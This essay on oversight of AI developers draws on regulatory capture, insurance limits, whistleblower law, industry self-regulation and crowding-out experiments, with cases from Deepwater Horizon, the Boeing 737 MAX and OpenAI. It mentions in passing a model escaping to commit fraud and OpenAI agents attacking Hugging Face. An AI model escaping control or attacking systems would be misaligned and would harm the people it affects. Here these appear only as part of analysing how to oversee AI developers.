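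Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Trout considers it practically certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake. If that limit is $5 million and one faulty model leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them.

### A loss that leaves nobody to sue

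An insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. A fair premium would be $100 million for the first risk and nothing for the second, because nobody would be left to make a claim. If the developer removed the second risk, its premium would stay the same. Strict liability and any bond that the developer forfeits after the event have the same gap.

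Insurance could still help indirectly. Trout expects that many precautions against ordinary catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. Better security around a model, for example, could stop it from escaping to commit fraud or to do something far worse. But this works only to the extent that the worst disasters have the same causes as the smaller ones.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and there are 1,000 of these near misses for every catastrophe, the developer should pay an extra $100 billion for each near miss. Few developers could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns, and insurers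 could not cover it either.

A government could instead charge developers a yearly fee for the risk they create. The fee would work even for a disaster that nobody survives, because the developer would already have paid. But without claims or a market price, officials would have to estimate the risk from evidence that mostly belongs to the developer.

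## Who makes the regulator do its job?

Inspectors and the officials who estimate a developer's risk have their own interests. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, for example when an inspector hopes to work for the firm one day or an agency depends on the industry for money or expertise.

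Anyone appointed to inspect the inspectors would need inspecting too. Hurwicz took the title of his Nobel lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Plato was more hopeful. In *The Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought the truth lay between these views, though he conceded that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

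Extra layers of inspectors also add less protection than one might expect. If a violation is worth $200 million to a firm, and each official who could expose it would keep quiet for $1 million, then silencing ten officials, one above another, costs the firm only $10 million.

### Hurwicz's ways out of the regress

Hurwicz's "intervenors", principled people with the power to stop misconduct, may be scarce where a society most needs them. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where corruption is rare. Government jobs seem to attract honest people where agencies are honest, and people who want a share of the corrupt gains where they are not.

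Guards can also watch one another in a circle. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1 and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched without adding a fourth. Hurwicz says the circle works if being watched makes the guards behave truthfully, which is a large assumption.

Suppose the treasure is worth $9 million and each guard's job is worth $1 million in future pay. A guard who steals alone loses the job, because the next guard reports the theft. But if all three agree to steal it, each gets $3 million, and nobody is left to report them. The owner could offer a reward to the first guard who reveals the plot. The reward would have to exceed $2 million, which is each guard's share minus the value of the lost job. With six guards, each would get only $1.5 million, so a reward of just over $500,000 would be enough.

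Jean Tirole developed the general argument in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner who relies on a supervisor's reports has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay to suppress it. But two inspectors could invent a plot and split the reward for reporting it, so the owner has to check an accusation before paying. Colleagues who have worked together for years may also punish one who informs on the others, which is one reason to rotate inspectors.

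In Hurwicz's most realistic example, members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. Hurwicz thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, since the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

Sting operations against inspectors work if officials gain more from exposing a scandal than from burying it. An agency head who would be blamed for the scandal has the opposite incentive. A sting also needs a crime to uncover, such as a bribe. An inspector who asks a company easy questions because he hopes it will hire him later may break no law, and in that case an ambitious prosecutor has nothing to expose.

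Voters are Hurwicz's last guard, since they can remove officials who tolerate corruption below them, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing towns chosen by lottery and publishing the results. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, found that mayors with several violations did worse at the next election if the audit was published beforehand, especially in towns with a local radio station. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that an audit also reduced later corruption by about 8%, but attributed most of this to fear of prosecution rather than fear of voters.

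Voters find it harder to reward disaster prevention than disaster relief, because they don't see the disasters that were prevented. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US spending on relief and preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though each dollar spent on preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage. A safety regulator has the same problem, because voters don't see the accidents it prevents.

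### Oil revenue and safety in one agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, sold oil leases in federal waters, collected the royalties and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had come to dominate the agency's work. Offshore oil brought in billions of dollars a year, and politicians of both parties wanted the money. Delaying a lease sale would affect the next budget, while a careless inspection might never be noticed. BP was also in a hurry, because the well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget.

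The commission found that MMS lacked the money, training and engineering expertise to challenge what companies told it. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The inspectors had personal incentives too. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that one of them had conducted four inspections of a company's platforms, and found no violations, while negotiating a job with that company.

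Within a month of the blowout, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS. The department gave its press release an unusually frank title, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*. By October 2011, one bureau handled leasing, another handled safety, and a third office collected the revenue. New rules barred inspectors from inspecting their former employers for two years.

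The results were modest. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. The absence of another spill on that scale in American waters is weak evidence that the changes worked, because about 40 years had also passed without a comparable blowout before 2010, under the arrangements the commission condemned.

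In July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that reunited offshore leasing and safety oversight in a new Marine Minerals Administration, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). On its page *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department cites better coordination and less duplication as reasons. Northey and Stevenson report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026) that leading lawmakers fear weaker oversight and want an investigation.

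The head of a separate safety bureau could succeed only by improving safety, whereas the head of the merged bureau can make up for weak inspections with a good lease sale. The department does have a point about duplication, and the 2011 split was never complete. Both bureaus answered to the same secretary, who wanted oil revenue as well as safety, so the reform only moved the conflict between those goals from the bureau to the secretary. The merger also leaves out revenue collection, so the old arrangement has not fully returned.

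It is too early to measure the merger's effect. On 7 December 2026 GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* urged the department to do more to ensure companies are ready for a spill, but the auditors finished their work only four months after the merger.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

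The FAA has delegated work to private engineers for decades, because it can't afford enough experts to check every part of an aircraft. It used to appoint many of these engineers itself. In 2009, Boeing joined a system that let the company choose and manage them. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this delegated authority, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

The House Transportation Committee's investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots. The company was losing customers to a new Airbus model and wanted to tell airlines that pilots could switch to the MAX without that training. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. If Boeing had fully described the plane's new software to the FAA, the agency might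 have required the training.

The Boeing employees who represented the FAA depended on the company for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

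Congress and the industry had pressed the FAA's managers to delegate more and certify aircraft faster, and the committee found cases in which those managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. Better information alone would not have solved the problem. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

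Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, and companies face penalties for putting pressure on them. Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems that can override the pilot. But the individuals who act for the FAA at Boeing are still Boeing employees. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still influence these employees' salaries and their position in a round of lay-offs.

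A month before that report, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, mainly blamed Boeing's training and oversight, but it also criticised the FAA's inspections and enforcement. The FAA limited production of the MAX after the accident. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing sign off some new aircraft again, in alternate weeks.

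The safety board can criticise the FAA freely because it does not certify aircraft and so has no certification decisions of its own to defend. However, it usually gets involved only after an accident.

### Giving outsiders the regulator's information

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more permanent watcher for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators get better results when they cooperate with firms and save harsh penalties for firms that won't cooperate. But cooperation depends on trust, discretion and repeated contact, which also make capture easier. An outsider can't easily tell whether a lenient regulator is being sensible or has been captured.

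Their solution is to bring a public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, into the relationship with three powers:

- It sees everything the regulator sees.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with the firm.
- It can sue or prosecute under the same conditions as the regulator.

The firm then gains less from capturing the regulator, because the group can still act. The group could be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want its position to be contestable, meaning rival groups can compete for it. This adds a guard with different interests to Hurwicz's circle. The arrangement could still fail if the firm can satisfy every group that might hold the position.

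Parts of the proposal already exist in the US Clean Water Act, which lets people harmed by pollution sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting. Firms have to file public readings of what they discharge, so a group can often prove a violation from the firm's own records. This doesn't help against a firm that falsifies its readings.

Worker representatives have better information because they are at the workplace. The Australian state of Victoria lets elected safety representatives order a temporary stop to dangerous work. In the United States, David Weil (1991) found in *Enforcing OSHA* that federal inspectors were more likely to visit unionised workplaces, spent longer there and imposed larger penalties. Unions may be more common in dangerous workplaces, which could explain some of the difference, but the finding fits the idea that regulators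 work harder when someone is watching them.

Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised that a group may be too zealous. If it sues over every minor fault, firms will stop volunteering information to the regulator. Secrecy is a further problem with AI, because a developer's file could include its security arrangements or details of a model's ability to help build weapons. A few security-cleared members of the group could read the file without publishing it, but they would need a court or committee that could act on what they found.

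### Who uncovers wrongdoing

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* they trace who first brought each case to light. The bodies whose job is to look for fraud did not do especially well:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
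| Industry regulators, such as the FAA | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

These figures cover only detected frauds. In a later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same researchers estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. They based this estimate on the much closer scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients faced after the audit firm collapsed in 2002.

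Employees often know the most about wrongdoing and risk the most by reporting it. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Money can make up for some of this. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries, though health care may differ in other ways too.

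Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties in cases worth more than $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose employees could already claim them under state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22%.

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in earnings by reporting a violation, and the report has a 25% chance of leading to a penalty. If the engineer gets 20% of the penalty, reporting pays only when the penalty exceeds $40 million. An employee might therefore stay silent about a small violation, or wait for it to grow. Because rewards depend on a penalty, someone who reveals a danger that no law prohibits gets nothing.

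### Protection for AI employees

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI developer can take serious risks without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap by barring frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

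The largest developers must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting problems and send each employee who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger in another team's work may have to rely on weaker general laws. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. It also offers no reward. A reward of 20% of SB 53's penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, would be at most $200,000 per violation, and a senior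 AI researcher could lose far more than that by leaving before their shares vest.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects people other than employees, including contractors, but mainly when they report breaches of the law. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations.

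### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes their jobs. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine how its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of the attack. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

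OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, violated its policies and broken its trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. In a public statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department had not acted. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

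In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI did continue working with METR, which it announced in November as one of its four embedded assessors.

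Outsiders can't determine from these statements who is right. Someone who works with outside evaluators handles a lot of sensitive information, so they have more chances to break the rules and to annoy their managers. If many employees occasionally share too much or keep access they no longer need, a company can also enforce its rules selectively. Outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for the same conduct, and the evidence on that is inside the company.

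California's law applies roughly that test, but it may not help here because talking to METR is not by itself a protected report, even though OpenAI had brought METR in. A simple remedy would be to add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. A company could still dismiss an employee who leaked trade secrets to a rival, but it would have to give its reasons to someone with the power to check them.

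Even if the dismissals were justified, they may affect other employees. The three researchers say current staff are afraid to speak. An employee who sees colleagues leave without a public explanation has to guess what they did wrong, and the safest guess may be that they talked too much. This matters because the embedded assessors depend partly on employees to tell them what to look for.

### An industry body for frontier AI

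*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published in July 2026, proposed a new American standards body to test the most capable models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the US securities industry funds to police its own brokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. He also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

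By September the plan had weakened. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

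| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm stay out? | Rarely, if it trades securities for the public | Yes at first, no later | Yes, since no law requires membership |
| Who pays? | The industry | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Who oversees it? | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody in government |
| What happens to a firm that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, it cannot deploy the model in the US | Not announced |

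Even FINRA, with all these powers, has critics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted". It labeled none in the first year, though a consulting firm that advises securities lawyers identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

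FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had a worse failure. It ran the Nasdaq stock market and was supposed to police the dealers there, but many of them were its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that, although dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, they almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so investors paid too much to trade.

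Outsiders uncovered the problem because the prices were public, and the SEC could force the association to act. In 1996 the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and it separated its regulatory arm from the market. No agency like the SEC would oversee the planned AI body, and researchers couldn't search developers' internal tests for suspicious patterns because there would be no public record of them.

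A voluntary body also has to satisfy the participation constraint, which means members must gain more by staying than by leaving. Suppose membership is worth $100 million a year to a developer, through public trust and a lower chance of tougher laws. If the body orders a delay that costs the developer $500 million, the developer does better by leaving. The body's staff know this, so they may never order the delay. Rules that cost less than $100 million, such as a common format for incident reports, could still survive. FINRA can be stricter because a brokerage that leaves loses its business. It also has more than 3,000 members, so it could survive losing one, whereas a body with three members might collapse if one left.

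The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry, although those representatives can have conflicts too. The article recommends that money from outside the industry pay for writing the safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. That would help, but an evaluator would still need guaranteed access to models, and companies currently grant access one release at a time.

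Capture can also mean using the rules against competitors. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because it keeps rivals out. A Chinese news report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says some people in the industry fear that the safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could exclude competitors, especially developers of open models, from writing the standards. The three companies could then write rules that suit their own products and are expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Meta and many open-model developers would probably escape the first assessments, but the standards could apply to them later.

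According to the same news report, the people under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's AI testing centre. The organisers had not approached everyone on their list. Barnes and Christiano both know the subject well, but each would have a conflict of interest, because the body is supposed to certify auditors such as METR and set standards for OpenAI. With so few experts available, it may have to manage such conflicts through recusal, as the offshore regulator did with inspectors who came from oil companies.

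Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, doubts that testing alone will change what companies do. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers also need measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to others and a requirement that companies fix what the testers find. The September plan could supply the standards and perhaps a reporting system. Only the government could impose a requirement that companies can't escape by resigning, and the founders have decided to do without government oversight.

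## Do controls designed for bad actors make good ones behave worse?

Most of the controls described so far follow Hume's maxim and assume that the operator is a knave. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey (1997) argues that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because laws built on distrust weaken people's willingness to do right, an effect economists call crowding out. He still wants laws strict enough to deter exploitation, but he wants them to convey trust towards the people who live under them.

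Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) argue that supporters of strict rules usually give two reasons for them, and that neither accounts for how the rules affect decent people. One reason is that people are knaves unless constrained. The other is that bad conduct does disproportionate harm, so a designer should plan for the worst case even if most people are decent.

This matters most where inspectors can't see. Suppose inspectors can check 40% of a plant's hazards, and staff deal properly with 80% of hazards, whether or not inspectors can check them. New fines raise that figure to 95% for the hazards that inspectors check. But the staff resent the fines and stop doing more than they have to, so the figure falls to 65% for the rest. The plant now deals properly with 77% of its hazards overall, down from 80%, even though its inspection record has improved.

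In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003), the British policy scholar Julian Le Grand calls public-spirited people "knights" and self-interested people "knaves". A policymaker usually can't tell them apart, so Le Grand looks for incentives that suit both. Whether such incentives exist depends on how a control weakens good will.

### Fines and controls as messages

The economist Samuel Bowles develops Frey's argument in *The Moral Economy* (2016). He treats incentives partly as messages, from which people learn what others think of them and what kind of situation they are in. For example, people may see a fine as a price and conclude that anyone who pays it is allowed to break the rule.

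People may also read a control as distrust. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), one player decided how many points to give another, who could either leave the choice open or insist on a minimum. Players gave less on average when the other player insisted on a low minimum than when the choice was left open. But Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times, with 476 people, and mostly found smaller effects. Players still resented being controlled, but usually not enough to make control a bad choice.

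A penalty can also lead people to calculate whether a duty is worth fulfilling. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked people to act as managers of polluting factories that had agreed to cut emissions. Those who faced a small fine and little chance of inspection cooperated less than those who faced no fine. They were also more likely to describe the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

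### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if parents were late, but the contract didn't mention any consequences for lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than 10 minutes late. These centres added the fine to the monthly bill, normally 1,400 shekels, and cancelled it after 12 weeks without explanation.

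The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published data:

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't decide between them. Parents may have felt that a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour, which they shouldn't abuse, and then felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted once it had a price. Alternatively, parents may have learned from the fine how severely the centre would respond. Before it, a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would exclude the child. Afterwards, parents could infer that the centre probably had nothing worse in mind than a 10-shekel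 fine.

The information theory more easily explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents remembered what they had learned. To explain this through social norms, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." The explanations also call for different remedies. A regulator who has revealed too much leniency can announce that harsher steps will follow, but that may not restore a lost sense of duty.

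The earlier compliance condition can include conscience. If *m* is what breaking the rule costs the operator in guilt, the operator complies when

(*p* − *q*)*F* + *m* ≥ *b*.

Suppose a parent would always have to pay any fine for lateness. Arriving half an hour late is worth 30 shekels to the parent, but the guilt would be as bad as losing 35, so the parent arrives on time. If a 10-shekel fine removes the guilt, the parent comes late. A 40-shekel fine would keep the parent punctual even without guilt. A penalty large enough to deter a knave also deters someone who no longer feels guilty. Crowding out is therefore mainly a danger when penalties are too small to deter, or when nobody can detect the violation and conscience is the only control.

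### When fines weaken good will and when they don't

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein distrusted the day-care data. In comments that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres, this time recording each family's lateness and arranging for Rubinstein to call the managers. Lateness again rose with the fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before, which suggests that the fine did more to free parents already inclined to be late than to make punctual parents late.

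In later online surveys, by contrast, people who imagined themselves as the parents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, though their answers may not match how they would act if they faced a real one.

Late pick-ups fell after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a drop from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than the cost to the town. The fine rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town did all of this at once and there was no comparison group, we can't tell which of these measures mattered. The threat of exclusion does fit the information theory, because French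 parents could not conclude that a small fine was the worst that could happen.

Deschamps and Pénin also point out that leaving violations unpunished can erode a norm. Parents try to be punctual partly because they believe others do, and they may stop if they see others arrive late without consequence. An honest refinery may likewise stop reporting accurately if it sees rivals fake their readings. In such cases a penalty can strengthen good will, or "crowd it in", by assuring well-meaning people that others won't take advantage of their restraint.

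A control can make some people behave better and others worse without changing the average. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Making people compensate the partner did not change average performance, but it made selfish people more reliable and public-spirited people less so. When the compensation went to the experimenter instead, public-spirited people became more reliable too, presumably because they could no longer see it as making up for their partner's extra work.

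However, a regulator may sometimes do better to let victims receive the money. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) found that people in accident-prevention experiments took less care when they faced a fine that went to a good cause than when they faced damages of the same amount. Perhaps people worry less about causing harm if their payment will do some good.

Moderate enforcement may be the worst kind. Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was moderate. With weak enforcement, people have to choose partners they can trust, so a reputation for honesty is valuable. With moderate enforcement, they choose less carefully, although cheating is still profitable. In a survey of the wider literature, Frey concludes that crowding effects are real and can outweigh the ordinary effect of a price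 in specific cases.

*In defense of knavish constitutions* replies that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that constraints make people more virtuous than they would be without them. The same may be true of business. If competition already puts careful companies at a disadvantage, removing the fines won't preserve their good intentions.

### Protecting pilots who report mistakes

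Crowding out matters for safety partly because regulators need people to report their own mistakes, and people may hide mistakes that the regulator punishes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

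The FAA set up a reporting programme the following spring. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that it failed because the FAA also punished pilots, and because pilots believed it had manipulated or left out data they supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the reports to NASA, which could act as an "honest broker" because it had no power to punish anyone.

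The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and anybody else can send NASA a report. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, keeps no copy of it, and removes other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement. It may still learn of a violation from another source and record a finding against the pilot, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

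- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude. The FAA has a 10% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000. Filing a report removes an expected loss of $2,000 and doesn't make discovery more likely, so even a pilot who doesn't care about safety should file one. A pilot who broke the rule on purpose isn't protected.

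The exclusions also make sense on incentive grounds. Investigators will learn of an accident whether or not the pilot reports it, so there is little reason to offer leniency in exchange for the report. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

The original waiver was more generous, protecting everyone involved in an incident from FAA discipline if one person reported it in time. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to remove what he called "blanket immunity", because he thought it prevented the agency from enforcing its rules. Pilots' groups objected strongly, and he accepted a compromise. By then, reports had led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in the rain. Reports can reveal hazards like this, but because they are voluntary, their number doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, and a rise could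 mean either more danger or more trust in the system.

The waiver also protects individuals, who usually gain little from an accidental violation. A company that saved $50 million through a lapse it called inadvertent would keep the money if reporting it cancelled the whole penalty. A similar system for companies would at least have to recover the savings, as EPA's Audit Policy allows.

### Random inspections and bad publicity

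Random safety inspections in California reduced workplace injuries. If enforcement damaged good will more than it reduced bad conduct, injuries should have risen. The state's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

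Levine's congressional testimony on the study (2012) reports evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. He also explains that the researchers counted compensation claims instead of using employers' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep more complete logs, which can make an inspected workplace look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, presumably because the plants recorded more of their injuries. Penalties can thus increase honest reporting if they are for failing to record injuries rather than for the injuries themselves.

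The California study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the lottery, so they had to build their own comparison group. The Department of Labor noted this in its review and rated the evidence "moderate".

A later study of federal inspections used a true lottery covering 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). This figure understates the effect of an inspection, because about 20% of the chosen workplaces never had one, while 24% of the others did within three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023),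 estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented by that estimate.

These are averages, so some conscientious managers may have become less careful while others improved more. But the net effect was fewer injuries. Most companies under a safety regulator probably resemble these employers more than they resemble parents facing a $2.70 fine.

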